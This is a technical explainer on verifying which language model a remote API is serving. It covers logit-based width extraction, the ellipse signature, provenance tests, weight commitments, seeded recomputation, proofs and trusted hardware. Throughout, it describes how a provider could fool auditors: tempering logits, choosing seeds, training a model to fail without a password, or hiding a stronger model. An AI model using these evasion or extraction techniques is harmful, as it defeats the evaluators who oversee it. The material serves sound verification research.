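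A real model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space, so 4,096 well-chosen logits determine the other 95,904. Log-probabilities have the same structure once the evaluator subtracts one token's value from all the others, which removes the constant that softmax adds.

### Counting the width

Two papers showed in early 2024 that a customer could use this structure to measure the width of a commercial model: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). The customer collects the full list of logits for many different prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This count, called the rank,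 rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches the width, $d$, then stops, because every further list is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

In practice, rounding errors make every list slightly independent of the rest, so the customer computes the singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, they found it at 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

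OpenAI's API returned only the top five log-probabilities, so both teams used logit bias to recover the rest. Suppose a customer adds 20 to the logit of a hidden token, and it then appears in the list with a log-probability 12 above that of the token that is normally on top. Without the bias, it would have been 8 below. Each request can recover four hidden tokens, because the normally top token fills the fifth place as a reference. The method needs only slightly more than $d$ tokens from each prompt, where $d$ is the model's width. For a width of 4,096, it takes roughly 4,096 prompts × 4,096 tokens / 4 tokens per request, or about 4 million short requests.

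Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of OpenAI's ada (1,024) for $1 and babbage (2,048) for $2. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths and asked the team not to publish them. Finlayson and colleagues collected almost 6,000 lists from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and any corrupted response would add a false dimension.

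The same effect could expose a server that switches between models. If some of its logits came from a model with a width of 4,096 and others from one with a width of 2,048, the rank would normally keep rising to 6,144. A penalty that differs from token to token, as in antidistillation sampling, would also tend to push the logits out of the subspace. With full-vocabulary access, either check would take only a few thousand requests. But the rival has a reason to refuse that access, because it also helps customers train a copy of the model.

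### Measuring width after providers restricted access

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough to block it if the API still allows logit bias, because a customer can raise a token's bias until the server returns that token. The bias required gives the gap between the token's original logit and the top one. The most efficient version of this approach took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the server returned the top five log-probabilities.

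In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) showed that the rounding that occurs when a computer adds a bias to a logit can reveal the constant shared by all the logits, which ordinary log-probabilities hide. In the 32-bit format they studied, numbers just below 32 are spaced twice as finely as numbers just above it. Logits of 30 and 28, for example, give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. If a customer adds 2 to the first logit of each pair and very slightly more than 4 to the second, both sums in the first pair round to 32, but in the second pair the second sum is larger, so the second token wins. With carefully chosen biases, Chen and Gong recovered the original logits of a small Qwen model for all 128 test prompts on each of three common serving programs. Knowing the constant also let them reconstruct the final layer of another small model more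 completely, without seeing any log-probabilities.

Removing logit bias blocks all of these methods. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated the width without it, using only the log-probability of each emitted token. They sent 20,000 prompts of five random characters, drawn from alphabets, emoji and mathematical symbols, because a model spreads its probability widely over the tokens that could follow such a string. They sampled each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2. They kept only tokens that had appeared after every prompt in a large group, which gave them a complete table of log-probabilities to analyse.

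On 32 public models with up to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Too few samples make the estimate too low, which may explain why the error was between 49% and 64% for the hardest models, even with a million samples per prompt.

The method is also expensive. A good estimate typically took around 400 billion tokens, or $400,000 at a dollar per million. A government could afford that, but the server's operator would easily notice billions of requests made of random symbols. None of the models tested was wider than 4,096, so the method's accuracy on the largest current models is unknown.

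### From width to size, and from size to capability

Parameter count depends on both width and depth, which is the number of layers, $L$. For a design like that of Meta's Llama models, Ellis and colleagues use a formula that comes to approximately

$$P \approx 2Vd + 13\,L\,d^2,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 128,000 tokens, this gives 8.0 billion parameters. Because the width is squared, overestimating it by 23% would raise the count by almost half even if the depth were known exactly.

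Ellis and colleagues estimated depth from response times. On a long prompt, the time a model takes to produce its first token grows roughly in proportion to $L \ell^2 d$, where $L$ is the model's depth, $\ell$ is the length of the prompt, and $d$ is the model's width. They measured this relationship on models of known depth and used it to estimate the depth of others. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count averaged about 53% when they had an accurate width. When they had to estimate the width as well, the average error in parameter count was about 65%.

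A rival could easily distort the timing by delaying responses to make a model look deeper, or by running the model on faster chips to make it look shallower. The rival could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768 by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise too weak to affect the predictions much.

A model's size remains uncertain even when its width is known exactly. Finlayson and colleagues point out that known models with a width of 4,096 mostly have around 7 billion parameters, but that a mixture-of-experts model could have far more. Such a model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The number of experts doesn't affect the dimensions of the final layer, so a model with 8 experts and one with 256 could have the same width.

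Size is a weak guide to capability. Post-training doesn't normally change the width, so a base model and the reasoning model built from it look the same in this test, even if one does far better on exams. Width also doesn't always increase from one generation to the next. OpenAI's babbage had a width of 2,048, but its replacement, babbage-002, has a width of 1,536.

Ellis and colleagues also describe a method from Li (2026) that estimates a model's size from text alone. The method tests the model on obscure facts that it can't work out by reasoning, and compares its score with those of public models of known size. The score could reflect knowledge stored in the experts, which the model's width doesn't measure, but a rival could train its model to claim ignorance.

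### Number formats and ancestry

An evaluator can learn the precision of a model's logits from a single response. Computers can store numbers in several formats, some more finely spaced than others. Between 16 and 32, numbers in the 16-bit format BF16 are 0.125 apart, while those in the 32-bit format FP32 are about two millionths apart. If the logits are in BF16 and fall in this range, the gaps between the reported log-probabilities will all be multiples of 0.125. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to the reported log-probabilities, gives numbers that a given format can represent. With twenty log-probabilities, they could distinguish FP32, BF16, FP16 and FP8. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

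The logits' number format is almost no evidence of what a model can do, but it might help to expose tempering. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.3 turns gaps of 0.125 into gaps of 0.096, which no standard format would produce in that range. This check would miss a temperature of exactly 2, because half of a BF16 number is normally also a BF16 number. A server could also evade the check by rounding the tempered logits before reporting the probabilities.

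Log-probabilities can also help show whether a model descends from a known one. A rival might have built its model by fine-tuning one whose weights are public, or by stealing a domestic developer's weights. In either case, the evaluator or the developer could study the original directly. *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (Kim and Lee, ICML 2026) tested a score based on whole-sequence probabilities on 182 model variants from six families. The score can be computed from the log-probability of each returned token alone, without control over the prompts.

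Across the families, the score ranked a true descendant above a similar but unrelated variant from the same family 85% to 100% of the time. It couldn't identify which descendant was running or reconstruct a family tree, and it failed when the operator added a system prompt designed to defeat it. It also didn't work without log-probabilities. Kim and Lee therefore recommend it for deciding which models to investigate further, not as proof.

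Reconstructing family trees of models requires more access. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the investigator can score any text and has test texts for each task on which developers might have fine-tuned the models. An evaluator studying a secret model would rarely have a complete list of those tasks.

A developer that suspects theft can also use its knowledge of the order of its own model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* tests whether a suspect model's probabilities, or its text, correlate with that order. An independently trained model should show no correlation, so the test can produce a valid measure of statistical significance. The test still worked when the server returned only text and each set of probabilities was estimated from a single request. Another version searches the suspect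 model's text for phrases from the training data, but it needs too much text to work on short posts.

### Changes between test sessions

Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial services by sending a one-letter prompt, "x", several times in each session and averaging the log-probability of each possible first token. They then measured how far these averages moved between sessions. To judge whether the movement was more than chance, they shuffled the responses from both sessions into random groups many times and checked how often the groups differed as much as the sessions did.

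Chauvin and colleagues tested a token-probability method on 290 altered copies of five public models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. A method that compared answers to multiple-choice questions could reliably detect removal only when about a sixteenth of the weights were gone, and one that compared generated text only when about half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes a small, highly structured change to the weights.

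Hardware noise limits how small a change the evaluator can detect, even after averaging. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), logits depend on the type and number of chips as well as on numerical precision, so moving the model to different hardware could shift the averages. When the top two logits are almost equal, the move can also change which token the server emits, after which the rest of the text diverges. An alarm therefore shows that the service changed, but the change might only be in the hardware.

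If a model's logits change between sessions, an evaluator with full-vocabulary access can narrow down the cause by checking whether they stay in the same subspace. If they do, the final layer is probably the same, and the operator may have changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the operator has probably fine-tuned the whole model or replaced it. Finlayson and colleagues found that the subspace differs even between neighbouring checkpoints of one small model.

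*Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin) describes a related method for servers that return only text. It looks for short prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, since a tiny change to the model can alter which is more likely. The method also found undisclosed changes in commercial services.

### The ellipse signature

Most models normalise the hidden vector before the final layer, which means they rescale it to a fixed length. This puts a second restriction on the logits. Both hidden vectors in the example above, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), have a length of 1, so they lie on a circle. The first logit is three times the first hidden value, and the second logit equals the second hidden value. The first two logits therefore always satisfy

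$$\frac{z_1^2}{9} + z_2^2 = 1,$$

which is the equation of an ellipse. In a real model, normalisation puts the hidden vectors on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a $d$-dimensional ellipse. (Some kinds of normalisation use one dimension fewer.)

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) propose using this ellipse to identify a model. Anyone who has the final layer can check a single full list of log-probabilities by reversing the multiplication and measuring the length of the resulting hidden vector, without the prompt or the rest of the weights. The researchers tested this on four public models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the rank test could no longer tell them apart. The outputs were still several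 orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

Finding the ellipse from outside is much harder than checking it. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each list of log-probabilities gives one equation. The table shows how many lists are needed and their cost at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

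| Model | Width | Lists required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

These costs apply when a customer can get the log-probabilities of at least $d$ tokens after each prompt, which in practice requires logit bias or full-vocabulary access. The top 20 log-probabilities alone can rule out a model but can't confirm a match.

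The customer must then solve the equations. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with a width of 64. Extrapolating from tests on ellipses with up to 256 dimensions, they estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They know of no way to produce new points on an ellipse without fitting it first, so they call the signature hard to forge. But nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, and the difficulty grows far more slowly with width than a cryptographer would want.

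For a large model, an evaluator would therefore need the rival to hand over the final layer, which contains only a small part of the weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest giving this layer to a trusted third party.

### Tempering and the ellipse

In the four-token example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 1.8, 0.8, 2.6 and 0 into 0.9, 0.4, 1.3 and 0. The third logit is still the sum of the first two, so the list stays in the subspace. But reversing the multiplication gives a hidden vector of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5 instead of 1.

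If the server always uses a temperature of 2, every hidden vector has a length of 0.5, and the outputs lie on a smaller ellipse of the same shape. An evaluator who has the real final layer can detect this change and undo it. An evaluator who only inferred the ellipse from the outputs could not detect it, because an unaltered model whose values in $W$ were half as large would produce the same outputs. A rival that had agreed to hand over its final layer could also halve the values before doing so.

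If the temperature varies from query to query, the lengths vary too. One list might give 0.5 and the next 0.8, so the outputs all stay in the subspace but don't lie on any one ellipse. The ellipse test would therefore detect the change, but the rank test would not. In a model like the one in the example, the evaluator could also work out the temperature of each query, since a length of 0.8 corresponds to a temperature of 1.25. If the server chooses a new temperature for every request, the evaluator can detect this with far less work by sending the same prompt twice and checking whether all the gaps between log-probabilities have changed by the same factor, which hardware noise is unlikely to cause.

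The signature is hard to forge without the model's weights, but the rival has them. It can pick any hidden vector of the right length, multiply it by $W$ and report the result. In the example, the server could compute the hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) for a prompt but report the logits for (0.8, −0.6), which also lie exactly on the ellipse. An evaluator could use the signature to expose a company that falsely claimed to be serving the rival's model, but not to show that the rival's own server computed the reported logits from the evaluator's prompt.

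If the numbers are genuine, outputs that stay on one ellipse throughout an evaluation are good evidence that the final layer didn't change. The earlier layers, which do most of the computation, could still have changed. A rival could fine-tune them so that the model performs badly on weapons questions, or store them at such low precision that it makes more mistakes. The rival could also keep a stronger model on another machine, with an ellipse that the evaluator never sees.

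## Tying the reported numbers to a known model

To tie a server's reported probabilities to a particular model, the evaluator needs evidence that one set of weights, fixed before the test, computed them from the evaluator's prompts. The frequency test can show that the probabilities match the server's text, and the ellipse signature can show that the server's final layer hasn't changed, but neither test provides that evidence.

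To fix the weights in advance, the rival combines the file of weights, $W$, with a secret random number, $r$, and runs both through a cryptographic hash function. It publishes the short result before it sees any prompts:

$$c = \text{Hash}(W, r)$$

This is a weight commitment. Changing a single weight would give a completely different $c$, and nobody knows how to find a second file that gives the same one, so the rival can't swap the model later. The evaluator can't work back from $c$ to the weights. The random number also stops outsiders from testing a guess, such as that the secret model is a copy of a published one. If $q$ is the reported probability and $p_W$ is the one that the committed weights compute, the claim is that, for every prompt $x$ and token $y$,

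$$\log q(y \mid x) \approx \log p_W(y \mid x),$$

with a difference no larger than rounding errors can explain.

A commitment alone doesn't show which model the server is running. An evaluator can link the server to the committed model by comparing the server with a trusted copy, recomputing the server's answers, demanding proofs or relying on trusted hardware.

### Comparison with a trusted copy

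An evaluator who has the weights can run the server's text through its own copy and compare the log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues tried this with two types of GPU and two serving programs. The numbers differed slightly even under controlled conditions, and a busy commercial service adds further variation. When they used greedy decoding on 100 prompts, the commercial services' answers never exactly matched their own. An evaluator therefore has to tolerate some mismatch. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only test, but still not accurate enough.

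Tests that use only text are weaker. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a less precise copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their statistical comparison of texts did better on large models, except in the case described earlier, where the copy wrote only a fifth of the answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test of this kind. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, but only text from the server. For each response, the auditor takes the gap between actual and expected surprise, as Wu and colleagues did, and divides it by the standard deviation. Suppose a 100-token response has an average surprise of 1.4 nats per token, and the model would expect 1.0 with a per-token standard deviation of 1.2. The total excess is 40 nats and its standard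 deviation is 12, so the score is 3.3. The auditor picks a single temperature that brings the average score across all responses close to zero, which prevents an honest provider's unusual settings from causing an alarm. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3.

This test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, the test almost never raised an alarm, even with 400 requests. A state that wanted to look weaker might well choose such a similar model. The test would also miss a server that flattened its text with a single temperature, because the auditor's temperature adjustment would cancel the change.

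A rival would object to using this method on a secret model, because it would have to give a foreign government the weights, its most valuable software. An evaluator who had the weights could also measure the model's capabilities on its own machines and would have little need for the server. The method therefore suits published models, where the question is whether a server runs the published version. Bruckner cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial servers for Llama models produced text that didn't fit the published weights. Bruckner's own test of one-word answers has an error rate of 7.3% in each direction and needs a trusted server instead of the weights. A rival's secret model has no such server, because the rival runs the only one.

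### Recomputation with a shared seed

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) remove most of the randomness from the comparison. A server that samples tokens uses random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Many servers add a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature, to each logit $z_i$ and emit the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

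If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with its softmax probability. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the random numbers. In the example from the first section, Paris, Lyon and Rome had logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the seed produces 0.3, 1.9 and −0.5 at $T = 1$, adding them to the logits gives 2.3, 2.9 and −0.5, so the server must emit Lyon, which has the highest total. If it emits Paris instead, a rounding error of a few hundredths can't explain the choice, because Paris's total is 0.6 below Lyon's.

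The verifier runs the prompt and the finished response through its own copy in one pass, which gives the logits at every position without generating the text again, and then averages the gaps. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest server and the verifier. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished a server that stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 from an honest one (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the server and the verifier used different GPUs, the average gap couldn't reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one of the three models, but a different way of combining the gaps could.

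The shared seed also makes deception harder. A server running the 4-bit copy can adjust its temperature until the average log-probability of its text matches that of the real model. This adjustment reduced the accuracy of a test based on average log-probability almost to chance, while the seeded test remained accurate. At temperature zero the verifier doesn't need a seed, but a server could use the real model only for those requests.

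The evaluator should choose the seeds. If the real model answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, a server that chose its own seed would need only about 20 attempts to find one that produced a wrong answer.

Recomputation can also check log-probabilities that are too low to check by sampling. A single pass gives the logits of every token, so a verifier can check a one-in-a-billion probability as easily as a probability of 0.6. The frequency test would need billions of draws to check the smaller one.

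Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed activations. It detects 4-bit storage within two tokens. Passing shows that the model would produce those activations when reading the text, but not that the model wrote the text, so a server could take its text from elsewhere and still pass.

Whoever recomputes the answers must have the weights and the exact sampling code, and the evaluator must trust them to report the result honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun a declared computation and report only whether the results matched. The paper acknowledges that this requires access to code that could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

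### Proofs on a random sample

Verifiable computation lets the rival keep its weights private. The server produces a proof that a stated calculation on the committed weights gave a stated result, and the evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights. Proofs that rely only on mathematics are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove.

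Newer designs have much lower overhead. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding less than 1% for the server and about 0.1% for the verifier. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to its intermediate values and then reveals a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. The security argument relies on the assumption that models that behave differently also have different intermediate values. An evaluator would want to know how well this holds for closely related models, such as a model and a version of it trained to fail at weapons questions.

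*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) reduces the computation needed by requiring proofs for only a random sample of responses. The provider first commits to a full-precision version of its model. With every response, the server also sends a commitment to the logits it used. The auditor then reveals which requests were tests and asks for proofs. For each test, the server reruns the response on the committed weights, choosing the same token at each position, and proves how far the recorded logits were from the recomputed ones.

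One measure of this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the true probabilities of Paris, Lyon and Rome are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a server uses a temperature of 2 to flatten them to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the distance is 0.16. In Guo and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 70B, honest runs had a distance above 0.1 at only 0.017% of positions. The share was 1.7% when the server used 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model. Tempering should therefore be easy to detect if the server has to commit to the full logits behind its report. A version of the method that records only which tokens were in the top $K$ would miss tempering, because a temperature doesn't change their order.

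A single response usually provides little evidence of a small change. The audit detected 8-bit arithmetic in 1.3% to 10.3% of responses, depending on the model and the questions, with an estimated false-alarm rate of at most one in 100,000. But if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the audit detects 1% of those cases, auditing 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

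Only the rival needs the weights, and the evaluator has to trust only the proof system. In the prototype, however, the proof was a calculation inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so the evaluator would have to trust Intel too. This calculation also took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response.

Guo and colleagues also consider whether a server could pass by committing to made-up logits. They argue that a provider trying to save money would gain nothing by doing so. If the provider already runs the best approximation to the committed model that its computing budget allows, it can't produce fake logits that are closer to the committed model's, because the method of producing them would itself be a better approximation within the same budget.

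That argument weakens when the provider is a state hiding its strength, because the state is willing to spend more to appear less capable. It can run the committed model in full on every prompt to get genuine logits, and use a second system to decide which answers to get wrong. The server chooses the seed in this method, so for a short answer it can try seeds until the committed model picks a wrong option. For a long answer, it can alter the logits at one decisive token. One altered token in a 300-token response is a mismatch at 0.3% of positions. That would probably pass, since the audit misses most responses computed in 8-bit arithmetic, which average 1.7%.

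Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that require extra computing from the provider, and assume that it cheats on at least 10% of requests. If a state spoiled only 1% of requests, the same 3,000 audits would catch it 26% of the time. An evaluator could improve the chance of detection by choosing the seeds and by investigating any single position with a distance above 0.3. Honest runs of Llama 3 70B exceeded that distance at only about two positions in a million.

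### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with keys that the operator doesn't have. When the environment starts, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash. The evaluator checks this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's key.

Cai and colleagues describe how to use such an environment with a private model. The serving program is public, so the evaluator can inspect it. The program checks the hash of the weights whenever it loads them. It could also compare this hash with the rival's commitment, apply an agreed temperature and sign every log-probability it returns. This would cover every response, unlike a random sample of proofs, and would keep the weights on the rival's machines.

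The protection slows the model only slightly if the operator sets it up well. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip. Chrapek and Copik (2025) also used H100s in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Test | Chip and conditions | Loss of throughput |
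|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100, one request at a time | 15% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100, 64 requests at once | 3% |
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unmodified serving software | 30–40% |

Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead of their setup and assumed it was secure, but two rival governments couldn't assume that. The attestation depends on keys from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. A Chinese evaluator testing an American model would have to trust that neither company would sign a false measurement for the US government. An American evaluator testing a Chinese model might accept those keys, but China would have to trust that the chips wouldn't leak its weights. The machine would also be in a Chinese building, where engineers could physically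 attack it. If China used Huawei's chips instead, the American evaluator would have to trust Huawei's keys.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that attackers could break the current protections. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has used existing protected chips to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows that the approach can work between willing organisations, which is easier than making it work between rival states.

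### How many answers to check

An evaluator who reruns or demands proofs for only some answers has to decide how many to check. The detection formula for control questions from Godinot and colleagues applies here too. It is simpler if the evaluator picks the sample after the server has committed to all its answers, because the server then can't tell which ones will be checked. If the server falsified $m$ of $n$ answers and the evaluator checks $k$, the chance of detection is $1 - (1 - m/n)^k$. For example, if a server falsifies 100 of 5,000 answers, checking 150 at random catches it with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 95%.

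Checking a sample of answers works less well if a few answers can change the conclusion. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider might hide a one-point difference in how a classifier treats two groups by changing just two answers out of 400. A rival could also hide a capability by spoiling ten answers about weapons. Checking 150 of 5,000 answers would catch this only 26% of the time. But if the test has 200 weapons questions and the evaluator checks 100 of them, it will find at least one spoiled answer more than 99.9% of the time.

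A rival that doesn't know which answers the auditor will read also has to falsify more of its answers. In one of Godinot and colleagues' experiments, which used data on criminal defendants, a provider that knew which answers would be read could hide half of a racial disparity by changing 39 of them. A provider that didn't know had to change 156 answers across a set twice as large, and its chance of being detected with 50 control questions rose from 68% to 90%.

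### A worked protocol

Two governments could combine these methods as follows.

1. The rival commits to its weights, its serving program and any hidden instructions that the program adds to prompts. If the agreement covers both a base model and a post-trained one, it makes a commitment for each.
2. Both sides run a model with public weights on the rival's server and at a neutral site. This shows how much honest log-probabilities differ between the two sets of machines, and they agree on a tolerance.
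3. The evaluator sends 5,000 secret prompts, each with a seed that it chose. The server returns the text and log-probabilities, and the rival signs every response.
4. After the last response, the evaluator draws 150 at random, plus a larger share from the subjects it cares about most.
5. The rival brings its weights to the neutral site, where both sides confirm that they match the commitment. The site recomputes the selected responses and releases only the number that fall outside the tolerance.

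Baker and colleagues suggest that the evaluator's side supply, secure and operate the computers at such a site, so that it can trust the results. The rival would supervise their use and control everything that leaves the building, including electronic signals and storage devices, so that nobody could remove the weights. Nobody has yet built such a site for this purpose, and each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the equipment or the building.

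If all 150 randomly chosen responses match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the server falsified fewer than 2% of the 5,000 responses. The evaluator can then use the log-probabilities in the methods from earlier sections, including those that depend on very small probabilities.

The protocol can't show that the committed model performed as well as it could. A developer could train a model to fail at certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password, and the recomputed answers would still match the reported ones. The neutral site could also be used to search for such behaviour, for example by training the model briefly on the tasks it failed, but the rival would have to agree to much more intrusive tests.

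### A stronger model kept elsewhere

The largest gap is that the rival chooses which model to commit to, so it could commit to last year's model and pass every check without cheating. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking a declared use of computers and checking that there are no undeclared uses, and this protocol does only the first. To rule out a stronger model, the evaluator would also have to account for the computers in the rival's known data centres and look for secret data centres.

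*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a known data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Power meters could provide a separate check. Baker and colleagues note that a large undeclared job would use more electricity than the declared work requires. For secret data centres, they suggest tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, along with whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work.

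Most of these measures are meant to detect computers in use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so monitoring that began early enough might reveal it. But a model the rival finished training before monitoring began could stay on a storage drive throughout the inspection, using no chips and sending no traffic. The evaluator would probably learn of it only from someone who knew about it or from a stolen document.
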